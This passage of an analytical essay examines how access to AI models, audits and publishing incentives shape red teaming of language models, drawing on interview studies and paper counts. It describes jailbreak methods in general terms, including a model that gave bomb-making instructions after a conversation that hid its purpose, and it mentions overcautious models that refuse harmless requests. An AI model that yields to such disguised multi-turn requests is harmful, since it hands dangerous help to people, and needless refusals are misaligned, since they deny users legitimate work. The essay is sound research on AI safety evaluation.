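Charnock and colleagues say both tools need to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations, and that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Counting 500 known phrases in a fine-tuning dataset would be a sensible place to begin, because it is far less demanding than running gradient attacks on a trillion-parameter model inside an enclave.

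An enclave also can't guarantee that the company has put in the right data. The company could leave out an embarrassing file, and the count would come back as zero. Someone would have to check that the data in the enclave was the data used in training, which requires either a cryptographic record made during training or an inspector with access to the company's systems.

No enclave prevents leaks that come from people or stolen passwords. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how the organization sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who can see the most sensitive material, mainly to stop leaks in conversation and through its computer systems. Despite these measures, attackers stole one of METR's API keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems. The key worked only for public models, and a key to a helpful-only model would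 have been much more useful to the attackers. METR believes they saw nothing sensitive.

Universities are more open than METR by design, with visitors, shared machines and students who leave every year, so a company could reasonably ask more of them before granting deep access. For the most sensitive work, it could also require researchers to come to its offices, as inspectors do in other industries, though that would favor groups that are nearby or can pay for travel.

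### Audits and who pays the auditor

Access could also become routine through audits, much as accountants see a company's private books. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the leading AI companies, with secure access to model internals, training records, internal documents and staff. The auditors would assess the whole organization, including models that only its staff use. Their conclusions would expire when the facts behind them change, for example when the company updates the model.

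Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for every frontier developer. At the next level, which they want the most advanced companies to reach soon, auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

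An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, as the history of financial auditing shows. Most of the proposed remedies also come from financial auditing. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for lenient auditors, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. An independent body, modeled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

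These rules would restrain auditors once they are hired, but they wouldn't stop a company from choosing the auditor it finds most agreeable. To prevent that, a regulator or an insurer would have to choose the auditor or share in the decision. Many contributors to the report work for METR, Apollo, Transluce and other organizations that could do the auditing, so they have an interest in the outcome, though their experience of what companies withhold is still valuable.

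University researchers could join such audits as specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors when they lack expertise, and their report lists addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm among the risks to audit. A laboratory that studies dialect bias or chatbots' effects on teenagers has expertise that few auditing firms can match. But an audit has a set scope, so a professor who joined one would have less freedom to pursue an unexpected result than in their own laboratory. The report also recommends safe harbors for good-faith research, which would cover academics who never join an audit.

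### Public computing and equal access

Governments can pay for computing without asking any AI company for permission. Researchers can then apply for time on a public machine, download an open-weight model and change it as they like. Renting the 32 H100 chips that Kimi K3 needs costs $1,536 a day at Hyperstack's prices, or about $46,000 for 30 days, which a national research program can afford but most doctoral students can't. Public computing lets academics develop attacks at full scale, although it doesn't give them Claude's weights.

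*Model access for third-parties* makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to give selected outsiders the same models as a company's own employees, at the same time. The essay lists five causes of the present gap, roughly in order of expected seriousness: models that companies never release, delays before release, safeguards, prices and usage limits, and the lack of fine-tuning. Companies would open their best internal models to approved groups at cost, and philanthropists would pay much of that cost.

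The argument is mainly about using AI for research and only partly about testing it. If AI speeds up research more and more, the same delay in access puts outsiders further behind each year. The essay gives figures based on a forecasting model. In June 2028, the newest AI would make software research 2.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a three-month-old one perhaps twice as fast. By February 2029, the figures would be 84 and nine. These are guesses, and such speedups may never happen. One reply to the essay adds that people who study models also need things such as fine-tuning and access to internals, so the newest model behind an ordinary API would not be enough for them.

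In June 2026, when Anthropic had shut off Fable 5, the essay put the chance at perhaps 10 percent that this would be the last generation of models on general sale. That has not happened so far. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1 and has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 to the public, though the versions with fewer safeguards remain restricted.

Companies object to equal access on practical grounds because it risks misuse and takes staff time. An outsider with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack. To limit misuse, Charnock and colleagues propose controls from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of everything a user does, and permission to see only what the task requires. Those controls would stop most careless misuse and make deliberate misuse easier to trace, but they can't prevent someone from memorizing a dangerous answer. A study of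 stereotypes doesn't need a model that will answer questions about pathogens, so a company could leave the biology filter on for most academics with little loss.

AI companies' staff time is a bigger obstacle to access for universities than for METR, because there are so many universities. If each outside group takes up a fifth of one employee's time, five evaluators need one employee and 50 university groups need ten. Standard terms would reduce negotiation, and Charnock and colleagues also suggest a single liaison for each evaluation. A research API would help more, because most of the work is in building it and adding another user takes little effort.

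*Model access for third-parties* lists academic laboratories among the many outsiders who might deserve equal access, alongside evaluators, grantmakers, policy researchers and engineers. But it leaves open the possibility that most of the benefit would come from three to five organizations. A company that accepted that argument could give METR, Apollo and AISI everything the essay asks for while still giving academic laboratories only the access that ordinary customers get.

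## Which kinds of red teaming come to be valued

The argument's fourth premise is that unequal access helps determine which kinds of red teaming come to be valued. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues make this claim but don't define "valued". The word could mean at least six things, and each would leave different evidence.

| Who values the work | How to observe it |
|---|---|
| Journals and conferences publish it | Acceptance rates for different kinds of submission |
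| Other researchers cite or reuse it | Citations and downloads, compared with those of similar work |
| Funders pay for it | Grants awarded, compared with applications received |
| Companies offer bounties for it | The faults that a program accepts and the sums it pays |
| Companies act on it | Releases that a company changed, delayed or canceled because of a finding |
| Lawmakers require it | The tests that laws and official codes name |

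These six don't always occur together. Hundreds of papers might cite an attack that no company acted on, and a company might quickly fix a fault that journal editors would find uninteresting. The number of papers isn't evidence of any of the six. If nine in ten red teaming papers test single prompts, reviewers may prefer such papers, or nine in ten submissions may be of that kind. Finding out which is true would require the rejected papers, which many conferences keep confidential.

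### The interviews behind the claim

To find people to interview, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched for "red teaming" on Hugging Face and on Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to their code. After leaving out work on images, mathematics, code generation and security exploits, they had 107 datasets and repositories. Academics produced 39 of these alone and 34 with companies. Companies produced 19 alone, and open-source communities produced the other 15.

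The researchers invited 76 of the people behind this work to an interview, starting with the most downloaded and cited, and 22 accepted. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, and all had a background in computer science. Only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed (19 percent), compared with 32 percent of the other invitees. The search also missed whatever companies do in private, because it covered only public datasets.

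Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search for successful attacks. One called it "a very hard exploration problem", because a prompt can be any combination of words and nobody can try them all. People who think of red teaming this way judge a method by its attack success rate, its coverage of the possible prompts, and the variety of its successful prompts. The other two treated red teaming as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or a chatbot contradicting itself, and scored their results against examples people had already labeled.

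Nineteen worked on single-turn attacks, in which the tester sends one prompt and judges one reply. Only three studied longer conversations. One of these described a model that refused to explain how to build a bomb when asked directly but gave detailed instructions after a conversation that hid the purpose.

Many interviewees knew that a single prompt and a success rate left things out. Two couldn't decide whether a model's reciting Ed Sheeran's lyrics broke copyright law and so counted as a successful attack. Another was unsure how to score prompts about smoking cannabis because the law differed between his home country and the one where he did his research. A fourth had asked a model in two languages whether using a phone for a long time would affect his eyesight. He got a sarcastic warning in English that he would ruin his eyes, and was told in Chinese not to worry. One interviewee thought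 that only a professional could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Yet none of the 22 interviewees had worked on red teaming with anyone from outside computer science.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners overlook the setting in which people use a model, the length of the conversation, and who in particular might be harmed. This is a fair reading of the interviews, but it is less clear that they show what the field values. The ranking by downloads and citations means that most of the interviewees' work was popular with other researchers, but the study did not compare it with unpopular work. Of the 22 interviewees, 19 (86 percent) used single prompts. If the same share of unpopular projects did too, then other researchers showed no preference for single prompts.

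### Whether access explains the focus on exploits

Only one interviewee's experience bears directly on whether access affects what researchers choose to study. That interviewee's laboratory lost its OpenAI account, which obstructed a study of harmful content. The loss doesn't show that the laboratory would have studied something broader if it could have seen the model's weights.

Multi-turn tests need no more access than single-turn ones, because the researcher only has to send more messages in the same chat window. Community-based testing, in which, for example, older people or recent immigrants try out a chatbot and report what goes wrong, also needs only a chat window. One interviewee worked without one. He had noticed anonymous users in an online forum discussing how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot, and his team collected their posts and sorted the conversations into six types of risk.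 Another interviewee ran sessions to test models in Spanish and Basque.

If limited access were the main influence, academics should have turned to such methods more often. The researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 dropped plans for fine-tuning and for studying model internals, the more technical work, because they lacked access.

Companies could still influence academic red teaming indirectly. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that industry's resources let it set the standards for method. For example, one researcher they interviewed used OpenAI's moderation tool to pick out adversarial prompts, then used Meta's Llama Guard classifier to keep only those that had drawn harmful replies, so both companies' definitions of harm became part of an academic dataset. This influence comes from tools that companies share rather than models they withhold, so giving academics more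 access wouldn't reduce it, and could easily increase it if the access came with more company tools.

A better test of the access explanation would follow researchers who gain deeper access and compare their next few projects with those of similar researchers who don't. If the explanation is right, the researchers who gain access should move away from technical exploits. But it seems at least as likely that they would run gradient attacks, which they couldn't do before.

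### Habit, reuse, publication, cost and regulation

Training in computer science explains the narrow focus of red teaming better than access does. One interviewee with a background in machine learning said of rewriting prompts that "this kind of work does not contribute much in terms of technology". A researcher who thinks this way will prefer developing a new search algorithm to studying how teenagers talk to chatbots, whatever access to models they have.

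Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace the idea of red teaming as a search to reinforcement learning, in which a program explores many options and learns from a score. Their figures don't fit this explanation well. Twenty interviewees thought of red teaming as a search, but only four described their expertise as reinforcement learning or machine learning, while 14 named language models or language processing. This view appears to be common across computer science. The study included nobody trained in another field, so it is hard to say how much difference computer science training makes.

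Researchers also inherit a narrow focus when they reuse old datasets, as ten of the 22 did. Two of them had found little else available when they started. Another chose a dataset that earlier papers in his area had used so that he could compare his results fairly with theirs. Each new paper that reuses a dataset gives the next researcher another reason to use the same prompts.

Researchers who reuse a dataset also inherit its faults. One interviewee said that BeaverTails, a popular collection, lists more than 100 harmful actions but that most of its sentences reword the same ones. Another discarded 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with the labels. Reuse also involves choices about which harms matter. A researcher who drew on AdvBench focused on illegal suggestions because he thought fake news about celebrities was less severe. Researchers who build their own datasets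 make such choices too. One team that built a dataset about social stigmas kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

There is less evidence on publishing incentives. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite earlier research showing that machine learning researchers tend to value performance, efficiency and novelty, and an attack that raises the success rate from 40 to 60 percent is easy to present in those terms. One interviewee got into red teaming through a competition at NeurIPS in 2024 and then expanded his entry into larger projects. But the study includes no comparison of how technical and social papers fared at the same conference.

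Cost encourages researchers to test single prompts rather than conversations, though the fee for using the model is the smaller part of that cost. At the $4 and $20 prices assumed earlier, with 500 tokens in each message, 500 single prompts and their replies cost $6, and 500 conversations of five exchanges cost $50, which most laboratories can still afford.

Labor adds far more to the cost of testing conversations instead of single replies. If a person takes one minute to judge a reply, 500 single replies take a little over eight hours, and 500 conversations of five replies each take almost 42. Someone must also write each new message in response to the last reply. A second model can write the messages and judge the replies, but this introduces errors. One interviewee said human evaluators were so hard to recruit that it was impossible to involve them at every step, while another had helped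 run a competition that produced more than two million chats. A company can hire more people than a university group can, so unequal budgets may explain more of the difference in their red teaming than unequal access to the model does.

But funding doesn't guarantee that red teaming covers a wide range of risks. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises, most of them run by AI companies. Paid crowdworkers and attendees at DEF CON 2023 had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. They mostly went for easy attacks, so they may have left complicated risks completely untested. Experts with more time chose different risks and explored them in more depth. The time limits encouraged easy attacks even when the model's owner organized the test.

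Regulators' demands sometimes have the opposite effect. The interviewee who tested models in Spanish and Basque wanted to check them against the European Union's AI Act, which he said covers bias as well as safety. He defined 22 categories of risk before he began. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 listed "harmful or discriminatory outputs" among the flaws that red teams should find. According to Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, the order's requirement to share test results applied to models that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety. The government has since rescinded the order.

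Habit and reuse are the best-supported causes, because several interviewees described how these shaped a particular project. The interviews can't show how much each cause contributed, and the causes reinforce one another. For example, a student trained to compare algorithms will look for a dataset that others have used, and single prompts are the cheapest to run on it.

### What companies and universities publish

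If limited access pushed researchers toward technical work, universities should publish less than companies do about harm in everyday use. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each received credit in proportion to its share of the authors. By this count, the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527.

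About one in eight of the universities' papers and one in six of the companies' concerned safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from the universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in real use:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
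|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Relative to their output, universities published almost three times as much as companies about misinformation and two and a half times as much about medicine. Companies published twice as much about accuracy, which customers notice and pay for. The two published at nearly the same rate about persuasion, flattery and addiction, and neither published anything about users who become addicted to a chatbot or form a relationship with it. All these subjects together made up only 6 percent of the universities' papers and 4 percent of the companies'.

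These figures are indirect evidence against the idea that poor access makes research more technical, because the group with less access paid more attention to bias, misinformation and medicine. But Strauss and colleagues didn't count red teaming separately, and six leading universities may not resemble the rest. Their word search also misses a lot. For example, it identified medical papers by words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have overlooked one that mentioned only patients. Companies may also study risks they prefer not to write about.

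Company papers, however, received an average of 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers. They were also more likely to be among the most cited 1 percent, even after accounting for subject. Companies' priorities therefore reach more readers, which supports the view that industry influences what other researchers consider important. The citation counts don't explain the difference, which may come from better equipment, famous products or the quality of the research. Strauss and colleagues also note that universities often supply the basic ideas that companies refine.

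They attribute the neglect of everyday harm to two other causes. The first is that companies have little reason to publish evidence that a plaintiff could use against them. The second is a school of thought, influential in several companies, that focuses mainly on unlikely but catastrophic failures of the model itself and so draws attention away from how people use the product. This school of thought later spread to universities through research centers such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, so it could also explain what academics choose to study, which fear of lawsuits can't.

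### What companies reward

A company shows which kinds of red teaming it values by which testers it invites and what it does with their findings. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used outside testers up to late 2024. The testing covered biology and cybersecurity as well as medicine, law, elections, self-harm, and bias in decisions about hiring or credit. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act on its own and seek power, while misinformation and bias were higher priorities for the image generator DALL-E 3. OpenAI's staff generally chose the first subjects, and the testers could then suggest others.

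The next steps favor findings of a particular form. A tester usually records a prompt and the reply, or a conversation, together with a category and a level of risk. Staff then decide whether the finding breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. Ahmad and colleagues want to turn as many findings as possible into automated tests, which are faster and cheaper to repeat than red teaming by people. For DALL-E 3, they had GPT-4 write many prompts similar to the testers' own. A classifier then checked whether the language model that passes users' requests to DALL-E 3 had refused each prompt or rewritten it enough to satisfy the policy.

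A company can easily turn a prompt that produces a sexual image into a test that it runs at every release. This is harder if a tester finds that a chatbot makes a lonely teenager more dependent on it over three weeks, because staff can't reduce that finding to one prompt and a correct answer. They could simulate the teenager, but they would have to decide what he says at every turn and how to measure dependence. The company might therefore test for only the first problem at every release, even if it considers both serious.

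Findings about particular groups can also get into the automated tests. GPT-4o can talk, and its testers had many different voices and accents. OpenAI used their recordings to build tests of whether the model works equally well for different speakers. So whether a finding gets into these tests depends partly on how easily staff can score it, not only on whether it is technical.

Companies show more directly what they want when they invite reports from the public. On HackerOne, Anthropic asks for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It is also helping to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks, on which a chatbot that gives worse advice to speakers of a minority dialect would score close to zero. But companies can choose to pay for reports of other kinds of fault, as Twitter did in 2021 when it offered bounties for finding bias in its image cropping.

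Six early red-teaming exercises reviewed by Feffer and colleagues all found problematic behavior in models such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and early versions of Claude, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The developers proposed or made repairs, but often disclosed too little for outsiders to tell whether they worked. In June 2026, by contrast, Amazon's report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards led the US government to restrict the model and Anthropic to train a new classifier. This is only one case, but it shows that a technical finding can have a large effect once officials connect it with foreign adversaries.

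### The case against narrow attacks

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams focus on the model and neglect the system around it. They propose keeping tests of the model, which they call micro-level red teaming, and adding macro-level red teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI. At the design stage, it would ask how people might come to rely too much on the system and whether anyone could interrupt it.

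If a hospital planned a chatbot to answer discharged patients' questions, a micro-level team would try to get it to recommend an overdose. A macro-level team would ask what happens when a patient with poor English believes a wrong answer at night, who would hear about it, and whether the money would be better spent on a nurse to answer the phone. The team could not answer those questions from an attack success rate, even a low one.

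Unequal access does limit academics here. A tester can't question a company's plans at inception without knowing about them, and needs documents and conversations with staff to examine later stages. METR's team at Anthropic may get some of this, but a doctoral student with an API account won't. Still, Majumdar and colleagues direct much of their criticism at companies, which have full access but mostly test products they have already built. Access is necessary for this kind of red teaming, but companies evidently need some other reason to do it.

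Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, are more concerned with who decides what counts as harm. Their essay argues from the history of social media and contains no new data. At first, platforms asked their own engineers and other employees to judge what to remove, sometimes under the rule "Feel bad? Take it down". Those employees often underestimated harm to women, racial and ethnic minorities, and people with stigmatized sexual or gender identities. AI red teams could repeat the mistake, because companies don't reward testers for knowing about language, culture or history. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4, but most had backgrounds in cybersecurity or in trust and safety, the work of handling abuse on online services.

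The comparison is plausible, but it describes a risk rather than a measured result. OpenAI's list of subjects suggests that at least one company had learned something from the platforms. The essay adds that a broad list may not be enough, because testers can look for bias and still miss it if they don't know the insult, stereotype or custom involved.

More testing by affected communities would help with that, but it has drawbacks. Gillespie and colleagues point out that asking people from marginalized groups to describe their own mistreatment, often without pay, can become exploitative. The work can also hurt people who spend their days imagining how a harasser or trafficker would think. Volunteers still depend on companies for access to the models, and companies decide whether to fix the problems that volunteers find.

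The critics disagree about what red teams neglect. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk they examined. Sixty-nine dealt solely with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech or instructions that anyone can look up. Only 19 dealt solely with risks that everyone would recognize, such as leaked private data. Fourteen covered both kinds and two covered neither. Feffer and colleagues think researchers spend too much effort on the disputed risks, and mention models that became so cautious that they refused to say where to buy a can of Coke. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues want more research on harm that depends on culture and context, which people are bound to dispute.

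The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In many of the 69 papers, researchers asked models for bomb recipes or indecent images, which is very different from studying how a chatbot treats older people. A researcher could reasonably want fewer bomb questions, more tests for leaked data and more studies of particular groups. The search for papers also used "jailbreak" as a keyword, so it was bound to find many papers about jailbreaks.

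These critics show that narrow attacks are common, but such attacks crowd out other work only if a laboratory, a reviewer or a company would otherwise have spent the time on something broader. That seems likely for a doctoral student, who has four years to write one thesis. At a company, narrow attacks could instead leave more time for other work. Ahmad and colleagues expect automated red teaming to free people to concentrate on the most valuable areas.

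### The case for attack success rates

Attack success rates are popular partly because they let researchers compare many models on the same terms. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) criticizes benchmarks but acknowledges this advantage. Most benchmarks for generative AI use single questions and answers. At the prices assumed earlier, a laboratory can run 500 prompts on ten models for $60, and another laboratory can rerun them next month. A study in which 20 teenagers talk to a chatbot for three weeks takes months to arrange, and nobody can repeat the same conversations with a different model.

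An attack success rate also lets outsiders check a company's claim that it has repaired a flaw. If an attack worked on 40 of 500 prompts before the repair and on 25 of 500 afterward, the rate fell from 8 to 5 percent. If the prompts in both tests were independent, the standard error of that 3-point difference is about 1.6 points, so the improvement is probably real. A skeptic can rerun the test for $6. A company's statement that its chatbot had become kinder to lonely teenagers would be much harder to check.

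Repetitive datasets weaken this argument. Suppose the 500 prompts are ten rewordings each of 50 requests, and that all ten versions of a request succeed or fail together. The test then has only 50 independent prompts, and the standard error rises to about 4.9 points, so a drop from 8 to 5 percent could easily be chance. The near-duplicates that interviewees complained about in AdvBench and BeaverTails are therefore a statistical problem as well as a gap in coverage. Researchers can fix this with a more varied dataset and still report a rate.

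Red teamers can also use rates to study broader questions than they usually do. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, for example, cite a study that compared rates and found some models 71 percent more vulnerable after a five-turn conversation. A student could send 500 questions in Standard American English and the same 500 in African-American English, and count how often the model answered the second version worse. The queries would cost $12. Most of the effort would go into deciding what "worse" means, and the student would want help from people who speak the dialect.

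Such tests measure what the model writes and not what happens to the person who reads it, which is their main limit. Schwartz and colleagues call a system's immediate output a first-order effect, and the long-term consequences of its use second-order effects. They propose pairing red teaming, which finds the ways a system can fail, with field testing, which measures how often those failures occur when people use the system normally. An academic can recruit volunteers for a field test of ChatGPT, but only OpenAI has the logs of other users' conversations.
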